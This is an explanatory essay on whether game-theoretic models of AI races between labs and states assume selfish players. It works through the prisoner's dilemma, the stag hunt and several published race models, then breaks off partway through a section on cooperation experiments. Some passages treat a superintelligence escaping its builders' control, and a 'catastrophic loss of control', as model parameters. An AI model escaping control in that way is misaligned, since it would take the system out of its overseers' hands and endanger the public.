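# Do AI race models assume more selfishness than people show?

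## What does it mean to call a player in a race model selfish?

A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose between speed and safety and gain by finishing first. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use such models to think about the companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence ("labs") and the states that might compete over it. Many of the models predict a race to the bottom, in which each rival lowers its safety because the others do or might.

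In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of other American labs voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the obstacle is each firm's possible expectation that a rival will press ahead if it slows down.

A natural complaint about race models is that their players are more selfish than people are. Testing this requires specifying what "selfish" means, because the word can refer to at least five different assumptions. Telling them apart takes a little game theory.

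### Two small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each of them, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes that player likes better. It need not stand for money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists being the winner and feeling guilt among the things a payoff can reflect. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

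Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to test a new system carefully or rush it out. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by taking care. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both rush and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by taking care. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with rushing as defection and taking care as cooperation, and mutual rushing is its only Nash equilibrium. The size of the payoffs matters less than their order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) writes as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation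 (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0).

The stag hunt looks similar but works quite differently. Two hunters can work together to catch a stag, or each can hunt hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the partner hunts, so the game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt the stag. But a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 for certain, while a hunter who goes for the stag gets 4 only if the partner does too. Going for the stag is therefore the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75 percent confident that the partner will join in. Two hunters who both want the stag can easily end up with hares because they doubt each other, which is why some writers call the game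 a trust dilemma.

### Repetition, public goods and prizes

Both tables describe one-shot games, in which the players choose once and never meet again, but labs face each other again with every release. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the pair did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this was not evidence of what would be rational in a single play.

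How much repetition helps depends on whether the players know which round is the last. If they know that there are exactly a hundred rounds, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last one. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the ninety-ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If instead the game continues after each round with some probability p, there is no known last round for this reasoning to start from. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who keeps to this rule expects 3/(1−p) in total. A player who breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1−p). Keeping to the rule does at least as well whenever p is one half or more.

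When p is three quarters, two rule-followers expect 12 each and two permanent defectors expect 4 each. When a rule-follower meets a permanent defector, the defector expects 8 and the rule-follower 3. These totals are ranked as in a stag hunt. *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an online essay, makes the same comparison. Repetition makes cooperation one of many equilibria but does not guarantee it, because the players still have to coordinate on it.

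The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Four players get 10 units of money each, and each decides whether to pay them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including any who didn't pay. Everyone ends with 20 units if all four pay and with 10 if nobody does. A free rider is a player who contributes nothing, no matter what the others do. If there is only one, that player keeps the original 10 units and gets 15 more from the pot. Each unit paid in returns only half a unit to the payer, so a player who cares only about money never pays. Published safety research is fairly similar, because one lab pays for it and every lab can use the result.

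In a contest, effort harms the other players. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both spend 5, each expects 45 after costs. If one lab raises its spending to 17 while its rival stays at 5, it wins about 77 percent of the time and expects about 60. But the rival can also spend more. In equilibrium each spends 25 and expects 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize, and neither is more likely to win than when both spent 5. AI race models often combine a contest with a public goods problem. In Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, for example, labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe.

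### The race to the bottom as an argument

With these pieces the race to the bottom can take the form of an argument with six premises.

1. Finishing first earns a lab much more than finishing second.
2. Safety work uses time or computing power that would otherwise go into speed.
3. Whatever its rivals do, a lab that cuts safety bears only part of the danger it adds, and that part costs it less than it gains in its chance of the prize.
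4. Each lab acts only on its own payoff.
5. Rivals' later responses do not cost the lab enough to make the cut a bad bargain.
6. No outside authority can hold the labs to a common rule.

Therefore each lab cuts safety, and all of them run more danger than they would accept under a rule that bound everyone.

The idea is mainstream. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as developers or states racing to deploy AI for advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. But the premises have different critics. Gan's model separates the first premise from the third, which he calls the hazard externality, meaning that a lab that speeds up keeps the benefit of an earlier arrival while much of the extra danger falls on its rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the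 case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject it, arguing that racing is not even in the racer's own interest. On the sixth premise, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom inside a sovereign state, but that this is much harder outside one.

Mutual rushing is not always worse for the players than mutual care. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each in a round and two safe ones earn 1, so a single round is not a dilemma. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect to earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding a ruinous setback. Mutual rushing is therefore worse only when the risk of that setback exceeds about 13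 percent.

### Five assumptions in one word

Premise 4 looks like the selfish one, but people who call a race model selfish may well mean another premise. Premise 4 also combines several separate ideas.

The plainest sense of selfishness is giving no weight to other people's payoffs. A selfish lab ignores the harm that a flawed system would do to people who neither use it nor own shares in it. In the dilemma above, rushing gains a lab 2 points against a careful rival. If rushing also inflicts a loss of 100 points on the public, a lab that weighs public losses at more than 2 percent of its own will take care instead. A lab that cares about its rival's payoff but not the public's would have to give that payoff a weight of more than two thirds. A little concern for others can therefore change a lab's choice in a race model, provided that the modeller includes the people who stand to lose most.

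Rivalry means valuing a lead over others for its own sake, beyond any benefit the lead brings. A government is rivalrous if it would accept slower progress at home so long as the other side fell further behind. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes this motive in the payoff, which is a country's own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. Rivalry can prevent cooperation in games where selfish players could cooperate. If each stag hunter subtracts half of the other's payoff from her own, sharing a stag is worth 2 to her, while catching a hare as her partner goes hungry is still worth 3, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Calling this motive selfish is odd, because a purely selfish hunter would not care how much her partner got.

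Another assumption is that a player has no personal stake in avoiding disaster. This is true of an executive who expects to collect a bonus before anything goes wrong. It is also true of the losing company in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of idealised AI races in which only a company that finishes ahead or level risks losing everything, and the one behind keeps its earnings however recklessly it played. But a player who cares about nobody else can still fear for itself. If a rush by either of the two labs described earlier brings a chance q of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, rushing against a careful rival is worth 5(1−q). Once q passes 40 percent, that is less than the 3 a lab gets when both are careful. Rushing against a rusher still beats being careful alone. Two entirely selfish labs are then in a stag hunt, where each will take care if it trusts the other to.

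A fourth assumption is that players care what others do only because it affects their payoffs, not out of fairness, gratitude or resentment. Sonja Amadae, a critic of game theory whom the Center for Humane Technology interviewed for *The World That Game Theory Built*, proposes testing this by asking whether you would cooperate if the other side had cooperated first. A player who wants only the payoffs in the first table would not, because defecting gives 5 points and cooperating gives 3. In the eighteenth century, David Hume illustrated the result with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart and who both lose their harvests because neither expects help in return. Suppose instead that a lab thinks it would be unfair to skip its safety tests if its rival had finished theirs. If its dislike of taking advantage of a careful rival outweighs the 2 points it would gain, it will be careful when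 its rival is careful but still rush when its rival rushes, so two such labs are once again in a stag hunt.

The last assumption is that players see no value in keeping promises. Suppose both labs promise a month of outside testing before any release. If they lose nothing by breaking the promise, the payoffs don't change, and the promise is what game theorists call cheap talk. But a lab that counts breaking its word as a loss of more than 2 points will test for the month even when its rival cheats, whereas a lab moved only by fairness between rivals would not. The economist Amartya Sen allowed for such motives in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts his view that people act on commitments as well as on welfare, and that their own welfare may be only one consideration among several.

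### Where selfishness enters

None of the five is an axiom of game theory. Game theorists require that a player rank outcomes consistently and choose what leads to the outcomes it ranks higher. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, tell their students that a "self-interested" agent may care a great deal about others, and that it merely acts on its own view of which states of the world are good. Amadae argues otherwise, or nearly so, claiming that game theory treats strategic competition as human nature. This is mistaken as a description of the mathematics, but it has some historical basis. The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, whom Sen criticized, took as his first principle of economics that "every agent is actuated only by self interest".

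The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player wants anything for herself. Two saints each want to feed starving children, one in Calcutta and the other in Bogota. An aid agency gives most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. Whatever the other does, each saint does better for her children by nominating her own city, so both do, and the children get the smallest donation.

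Suppose two labs want only a good future for humanity, but each believes that it alone would handle powerful AI well. Each may prefer both being cautious to both rushing, and prefer winning to either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that developers may value safety and still believe that going slower would leave them at a disadvantage. The race to the bottom can therefore happen without premise 4, if the labs disagree enough about who should win.

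The payoffs in a race model determine whether its players are selfish. A modeller who includes only profits assumes that labs care about nothing else, which is a factual claim that evidence can support or undermine. Similarly, people who cooperate in a one-shot dilemma played for money do not refute game theory, because their payoffs probably included more than the money the experimenter offered.

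Cooperation in a repeated game is much weaker evidence of unselfishness, because the prospect of future gains can explain it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms care only about profit, and a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits for good. The firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and when the risk is high enough, racing is no longer one. Fudenberg and Koh note that concern for the rest of society would make restraint easier still, but restraint is possible without it. A lab that slows down when its rival does may therefore be unselfish, or it may only be protecting its own profits.

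To separate the two, experimenters use one-shot games between strangers, where kindness can't bring a later reward. This method is imperfect because most dilemmas in ordinary life are repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on game theory suggests that people bring the habits of repeated play into the experiment, cooperate at first, and learn to defect after some rounds. An experimenter who looks only at first choices could therefore mistake habit for generosity.

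## What do the main AI race models assume about the players?

Whether a race model's players are selfish depends on their payoffs when they win, when a rival wins, and when something goes badly wrong. Modellers agree that winning is good, but they disagree about how bad losing is and how much worse a disaster would be.

### Enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later modellers describe as foundational. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because no other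 AI ever runs.

The maximum skill level, μ, reflects how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution adds 1 point to a team's score, while skill can add up to 10. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled and the most reckless one wins.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. If e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster.

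In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams then face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

To find that s, let one team shave its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s either way, and the team loses e when the working AI belongs to someone else. So the gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

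s = μ/(en)

whenever μ is less than en. If μ is en or more, the teams take every precaution and s = 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s in both cases.

When μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1/2 and face a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80 percent chance. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

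That zero depends on what the teams know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at μ = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
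| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety most. If they know all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead. A runner-up that trails by Δ can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That gamble is no longer worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, so the leader cuts safety to that level and no further. With a lead of 0.2, the leader is 20 percent safe at e = 1 and 40 percent safe at e = 0.5.

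An enmity of 1 is a strong assumption that goes well beyond indifference to other people. Even an engineer who cares only about herself would have an enmity well below 1. If a rival lab builds a safe AI, her stock options become worthless, but she goes on living, perhaps with better medicine. If anyone's AI causes an existential disaster, she dies, so she has a selfish reason to prefer the rival's success. Her enmity would reach 1 if she minded a rival's success as much as her own death, which would be extreme, or if she counted only profits, so that bankruptcy and extinction were both worth zero to her. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams with an enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to the other side's success, but leave them out of the analysis.

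Low enmity (e) doesn't have to come from kindness, either. A company whose shareholders also own its main rival has little enmity for purely financial reasons. In the model, concern for everyone else who would die in a disaster can only lower e, and a conviction that the other side would misuse AI can only raise it. When capabilities are unknown, there is a race only if e is above μ/n, which at μ = 1 is one half for two teams and one tenth for ten.

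### Copying whatever pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. A hundred developers race each other in pairs. They don't calculate their best strategy. Instead, from time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy, and it is more likely to do so the more the other has out-earned it.

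A safe developer pays a cost in every round and needs a fixed number of rounds to finish. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves faster, say 1.5 times as fast. Each round brings a small income from products, and the first to finish wins a far larger prize, which is shared if developers finish together. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and in any round it may be found out and earn nothing. Some developers are always safe and others always unsafe. A third type starts safe and then copies its opponent's previous move, much like a conditional cooperator, who contributes more when others do.

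When the prize is near and large enough to far exceed the income from products, the outcome depends on how much faster reckless developers move and how likely they are to suffer a setback. If they move 1.5 times as fast as safe developers, recklessness spreads whenever the risk of a setback is below about 78 percent. Below 33 percent, developers are collectively better off if they are all reckless. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more if they were all safe, but recklessness takes over anyway.

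Both boundaries come from comparing expected payoffs. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also expect half each, but they get it 1.5 times as quickly and keep it only if they avoid a setback. Two developers therefore do better if both are safe when 1.5 × (1 − risk) is below 1, which means a risk above one third. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Across one meeting with each type, an unsafe developer therefore gets three half-prizes, before adjusting for speed and risk, while a safe developer gets one. Safe behavior spreads only when 3 × 1.5 × (1 − risk) is below 1, which means a risk above about 78 percent.

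The conditional developers don't move these boundaries, because by the time one of them reacts, its opponent is permanently ahead. They do better in long races, where income from products matters more than a distant prize and there is time to respond. Having more than two developers in each race widens the range in which recklessness takes over against the common interest, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to win.

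Players who calculated their best move would behave a little differently. Against an opponent it knew to be safe, a selfish developer would earn 2 × 1.5 × (1 − risk) half-prizes by being reckless and one by being safe, so it would prefer to be safe if the risk were above two thirds. When the risk is between 67 and 78 percent, the game is therefore a stag hunt. Recklessness still spreads in that range because it earns more on average against a mix of safe and reckless developers, even though two developers who trusted each other would both be safe.

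Developers in this population don't need selfish motives, but few would imitate one that gave up earnings for the common good. This is a reasonable picture of an industry in which money and staff flow to whoever is ahead, but a poorer one of labs that stick to a founder's principles even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The model also leaves out the public. Han and colleagues warn that regulating a low-risk race could reduce social welfare, but they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff.

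### Two countries and a shared cost

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models two countries, such as the United States and China, trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

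For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20, x be one quarter and c be 10.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Accelerate | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c rises to 30, accelerating against a baseline rival brings 50 instead of 70. That is less than the 60 from mutual restraint, so this becomes a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 20 here, is greater than c.

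Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because one accelerating country already imposes all of c on both, and the other adds no danger by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and two accelerating countries might well be more dangerous than one.

The assumption that countries are selfish affects the result, up to a point. In the table, a country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains 10 and lowers the rival's payoff by 30, so it would hold back if it weighted the rival's payoff at more than one third of its own. Against an accelerating rival, accelerating gains it 20 and lowers the rival's payoff by 20, so it would be willing to hold back only if it valued the rival's payoff as highly as its own. Moderate goodwill therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country holds back only if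 it expects the other to.

Selfish countries can also cooperate if they choose repeatedly. In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with some probability, and the game ends when it does. Both countries keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the payoffs in the table, and interim profits that don't depend on pace, the threat of permanent acceleration keeps both countries at the baseline as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half. Above that, the race will probably end before a country that accelerates first can be punished. So the threat becomes less effective as AGI approaches, which is when the countries would need it most.

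### Racing at a loss

In all of these models a player has something to gain from the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that players may race even when they have nothing to gain. Its firms divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom". As in RAND's game, all players share the danger. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed. Beyond a critical market size, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

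Suppose, for illustration, that AGI brings a 40 percent chance of catastrophe whoever builds it, and that a firm values success at 100 and its own destruction at −200. Building AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −80, so the firm races to lose less. As Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they compete, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

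*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same argument about a race in which the winner gains a large advantage. If the runner-up would suffer from the leader's failure as much as the leader would, waiting offers no protection, so the risk of catastrophe does not affect the choice between racing and holding back. Normally, that risk would be a reason to wait.

It drops out completely only if one player's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. In the example above, a firm does better to stay out if doing so cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40 percent to below 10, perhaps because its rival then feels able to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues themselves find that when a firm can credibly commit to slowing down, its competitors slow down too. Much of the difference between pessimistic and optimistic models is in how rivals would react.

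These firms are selfish, but they do fear what a catastrophe would do to them. Concern for the public would not necessarily keep them out of the race either. If catastrophe is equally likely whoever builds AGI, the public's losses are the same whether a firm races or abstains, so, like the firm's own losses, they don't affect whether it joins. A public-spirited firm would still have more reason to spend on safety once it had joined.

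Even selfish firms may ask for regulation, because a rule that binds all of them relieves each one of the pressure to keep up. For this reason, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita said that such calls need not be acts of public-minded restraint. An AI executive's call for rules is therefore weak evidence that the executive is unselfish.

In an earlier model of dangerous competition, Polborn (2025) finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that additional ones make the players less reckless. Selfishness can also lead to delay as well as haste. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that profit-seeking firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait so that their rivals do the risky experimenting for them.

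### States that would rather not race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of those who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence, but argue that these premises imply it should not race. Artificial superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival, as the school of thought called defensive realism supposes.

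If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If it could defeat a superpower's armed forces, it would also endanger the state that built it if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even a successful project would give its controllers enormous power at home, which could undermine the democracy it was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing and will race only if they expect others to. This is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and the states most need a way to verify each other's restraint.

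The argument works only if these dangers outweigh what a state would gain by racing alone, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. The argument also relies heavily on defensive realism, which here means that states are selfish but don't value beating their rivals for its own sake. A government that did might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, in which case the prisoner's dilemma would return. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race, so a government can bring about the rivalry it fears.

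*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quantifies a similar idea. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. In the model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause and take every precaution. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a pausing rival. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the other state, and a loss of control is worth −C to both.

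When the states are equally capable, the winner takes all (W = 1) and there is little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas give two thresholds for C. Whatever the other state does, each does better to race if C is below about 1.6 and to pause if C is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less certain to decide the race.

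If one state is well ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose C is 2 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states paused. The leader pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races because it sees cutting corners as its only chance. Goodwill or fear in the leader does little to help, because the danger comes from the state that is behind.

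Roussel and colleagues say their model departs from Armstrong's by allowing a catastrophe to be worse than losing. The difference is mostly one of units, because any enmity below 1 in Armstrong's model already ranks disaster below a rival's success, and their payoffs translate into an enmity of W/(1 + C). On that scale, equally matched states in the low-uncertainty case race at enmities above about 0.39 and pause at enmities below about 0.10. In between they face a trust dilemma, which seems to come more from the all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing than from the different payoffs, since Armstrong's teams could adjust their safety by degrees.

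"Pausing" is also milder than it sounds, because one of two pausing states still wins in the end, only safely. The evidence that governments are coming to see C as high consists of open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. It suggests that concern has grown, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad for it as victory would be good.

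### Profit-seeking firms that pace each other

The states in these models choose once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that keeps exactly level with the threshold is pacing and runs no risk. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

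A single number, the effective hazard, summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. It defines three regions.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study keeps them level with the threshold forever.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing no longer is.

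Racing firms advance faster than pacing firms by 1 − g. If both firms advance, each unit of capability raises a firm's profit at rate α − β. The lower cutoff is the profit each firm gains when both race instead of pace. If the hazard is smaller than this gain, both firms are better off racing together than pacing together, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. If a firm's rival is certain to race, slowing down would not slow the rival, so the firm loses the full α in profit for each unit of capability it gives up. Slowing down is then worthwhile only if the hazard is above the higher cutoff.

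With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level and pace together earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit, about 16 percent more than the 0.345 they earn by racing. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down until a determined rival catches up, and then races again, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along, so neither firm will slow down first without some confidence that the other will too.

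Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the safe path is itself fast and a firm gives up little speed by staying on it. Delay raises them. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose so much by waiting for the threshold to catch up that it may keep racing even where pacing would have been stable from the start.

A lab's internal models can be well ahead of those it has released, so Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see each other's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks away can then race unobserved during the delay and keep the lead it has built. Pacing fails in the low-risk region whatever the delay, and it can hold at high risk with any delay. In the middle region, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. Firms can therefore gain by committing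 to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh find that fast monitoring limits how far the two firms go in this model, because a firm that continues after its rival has stopped gains very little before it learns that the rival has stopped.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information about rivals makes races more dangerous, but the two models let players use that information differently. Armstrong's teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's move, and expecting a response restrains both of them.

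Fudenberg and Koh expect concern for society to make pacing easier. That concern would matter most at low risk, where both firms prefer to race and ignore the damage to everyone else. At intermediate risk, both firms already prefer pacing but lack assurance that the other will pace too.

### Which kinds of selfishness the models use

In all of these models, players have no dislike of taking advantage of a careful rival and no reluctance to break their word, so the models assume selfishness in those two senses. Even the conditional developers in Han's population follow a fixed rule that spreads only if its payoff is high enough. The table compares the models on the other three senses.

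| Model | Gives no weight to others' payoffs? | Rivalrous? | No personal stake in disaster? | Does racing depend on this selfishness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes, except through e | Possibly, if e is near 1 | Possibly, if e is near 1 | It depends on enmity. With capabilities unknown, teams take full care once e is μ/n or less. |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, because developers copy whatever pays | No | No, a setback costs an unsafe developer everything | Yes at intermediate risk. At low risk racing is best for the developers as a group, though perhaps not for the public. |
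| Abraham and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game distrust is enough. |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly. Expecting rivals to race can be reason enough to join. |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes | No, states seek only security | No | No. States race out of distrust. |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Possibly, through W | No | Partly. States race if winning matters enough to them compared with C, or if they distrust each other. |
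| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes | No | Partly, since a disaster costs a firm only its profits | Yes at low risk, if the public's losses are large enough. At intermediate risk distrust is enough. |

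## How selfish are people in cooperation experiments?

Most race models assume that a player gives no weight to anyone else's payoff. Economists and psychologists have tested that assumption for decades by having anonymous strangers play one-shot games for money. A person who understood the rules and wanted only money would defect in a prisoner's dilemma and contribute nothing to a public good.

### How often strangers cooperate

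David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis covered 37 studies of prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. People cooperated 47 percent of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 5 to 97 percent. In some studies, players could talk first, which raises cooperation, so the average for strangers who can't talk is probably lower. Even so, in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), about half of the participants with partners labelled as human cooperated in a one-shot dilemma.

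Differences in payoffs explain part of the wide range. In the dilemma between labs A and B, the risk of cooperating is getting 0 instead of 1 if the rival rushes, and the temptation to defect is getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival takes care. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that risk best explained how cooperation varied across one-shot games. Mengel concluded in an article for the LSE that people often fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy.

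If that were right, it would support modellers who see the AI race as a trust dilemma. But *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) reports the opposite. In its one-shot experiments, temptation had the largest effect on cooperation and risk had no significant effect. Temptation also made participants more pessimistic about their partners. The experiments varied risk and temptation independently, which is a cleaner test than comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Mengel's data cover a far wider range of games, though, so whether fear or greed matters more remains open.

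In public goods games, John Ledyard's 1995 survey found that people typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money in one-shot games and in the first round of repeated ones. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis put the average over all rounds at about 38 percent. Newer first-round figures are similar. For example, in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2025), students in Prague gave an average of 4.68 of their 10 tokens.

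*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no increase in giving when each token helped more, in games that participants played only once. People who give in order to help should give more in that case, so a gift of half one's money may be a poor measure of concern for others. Many participants may simply have thought that about half was a reasonable amount to give.

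### Asking people what they would give

Someone who contributes nothing may be selfish, or may be fair-minded but expect others to contribute nothing. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to distinguish the two. They put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed to the common project returned 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the contributor, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the other three gained 1.2 in total.

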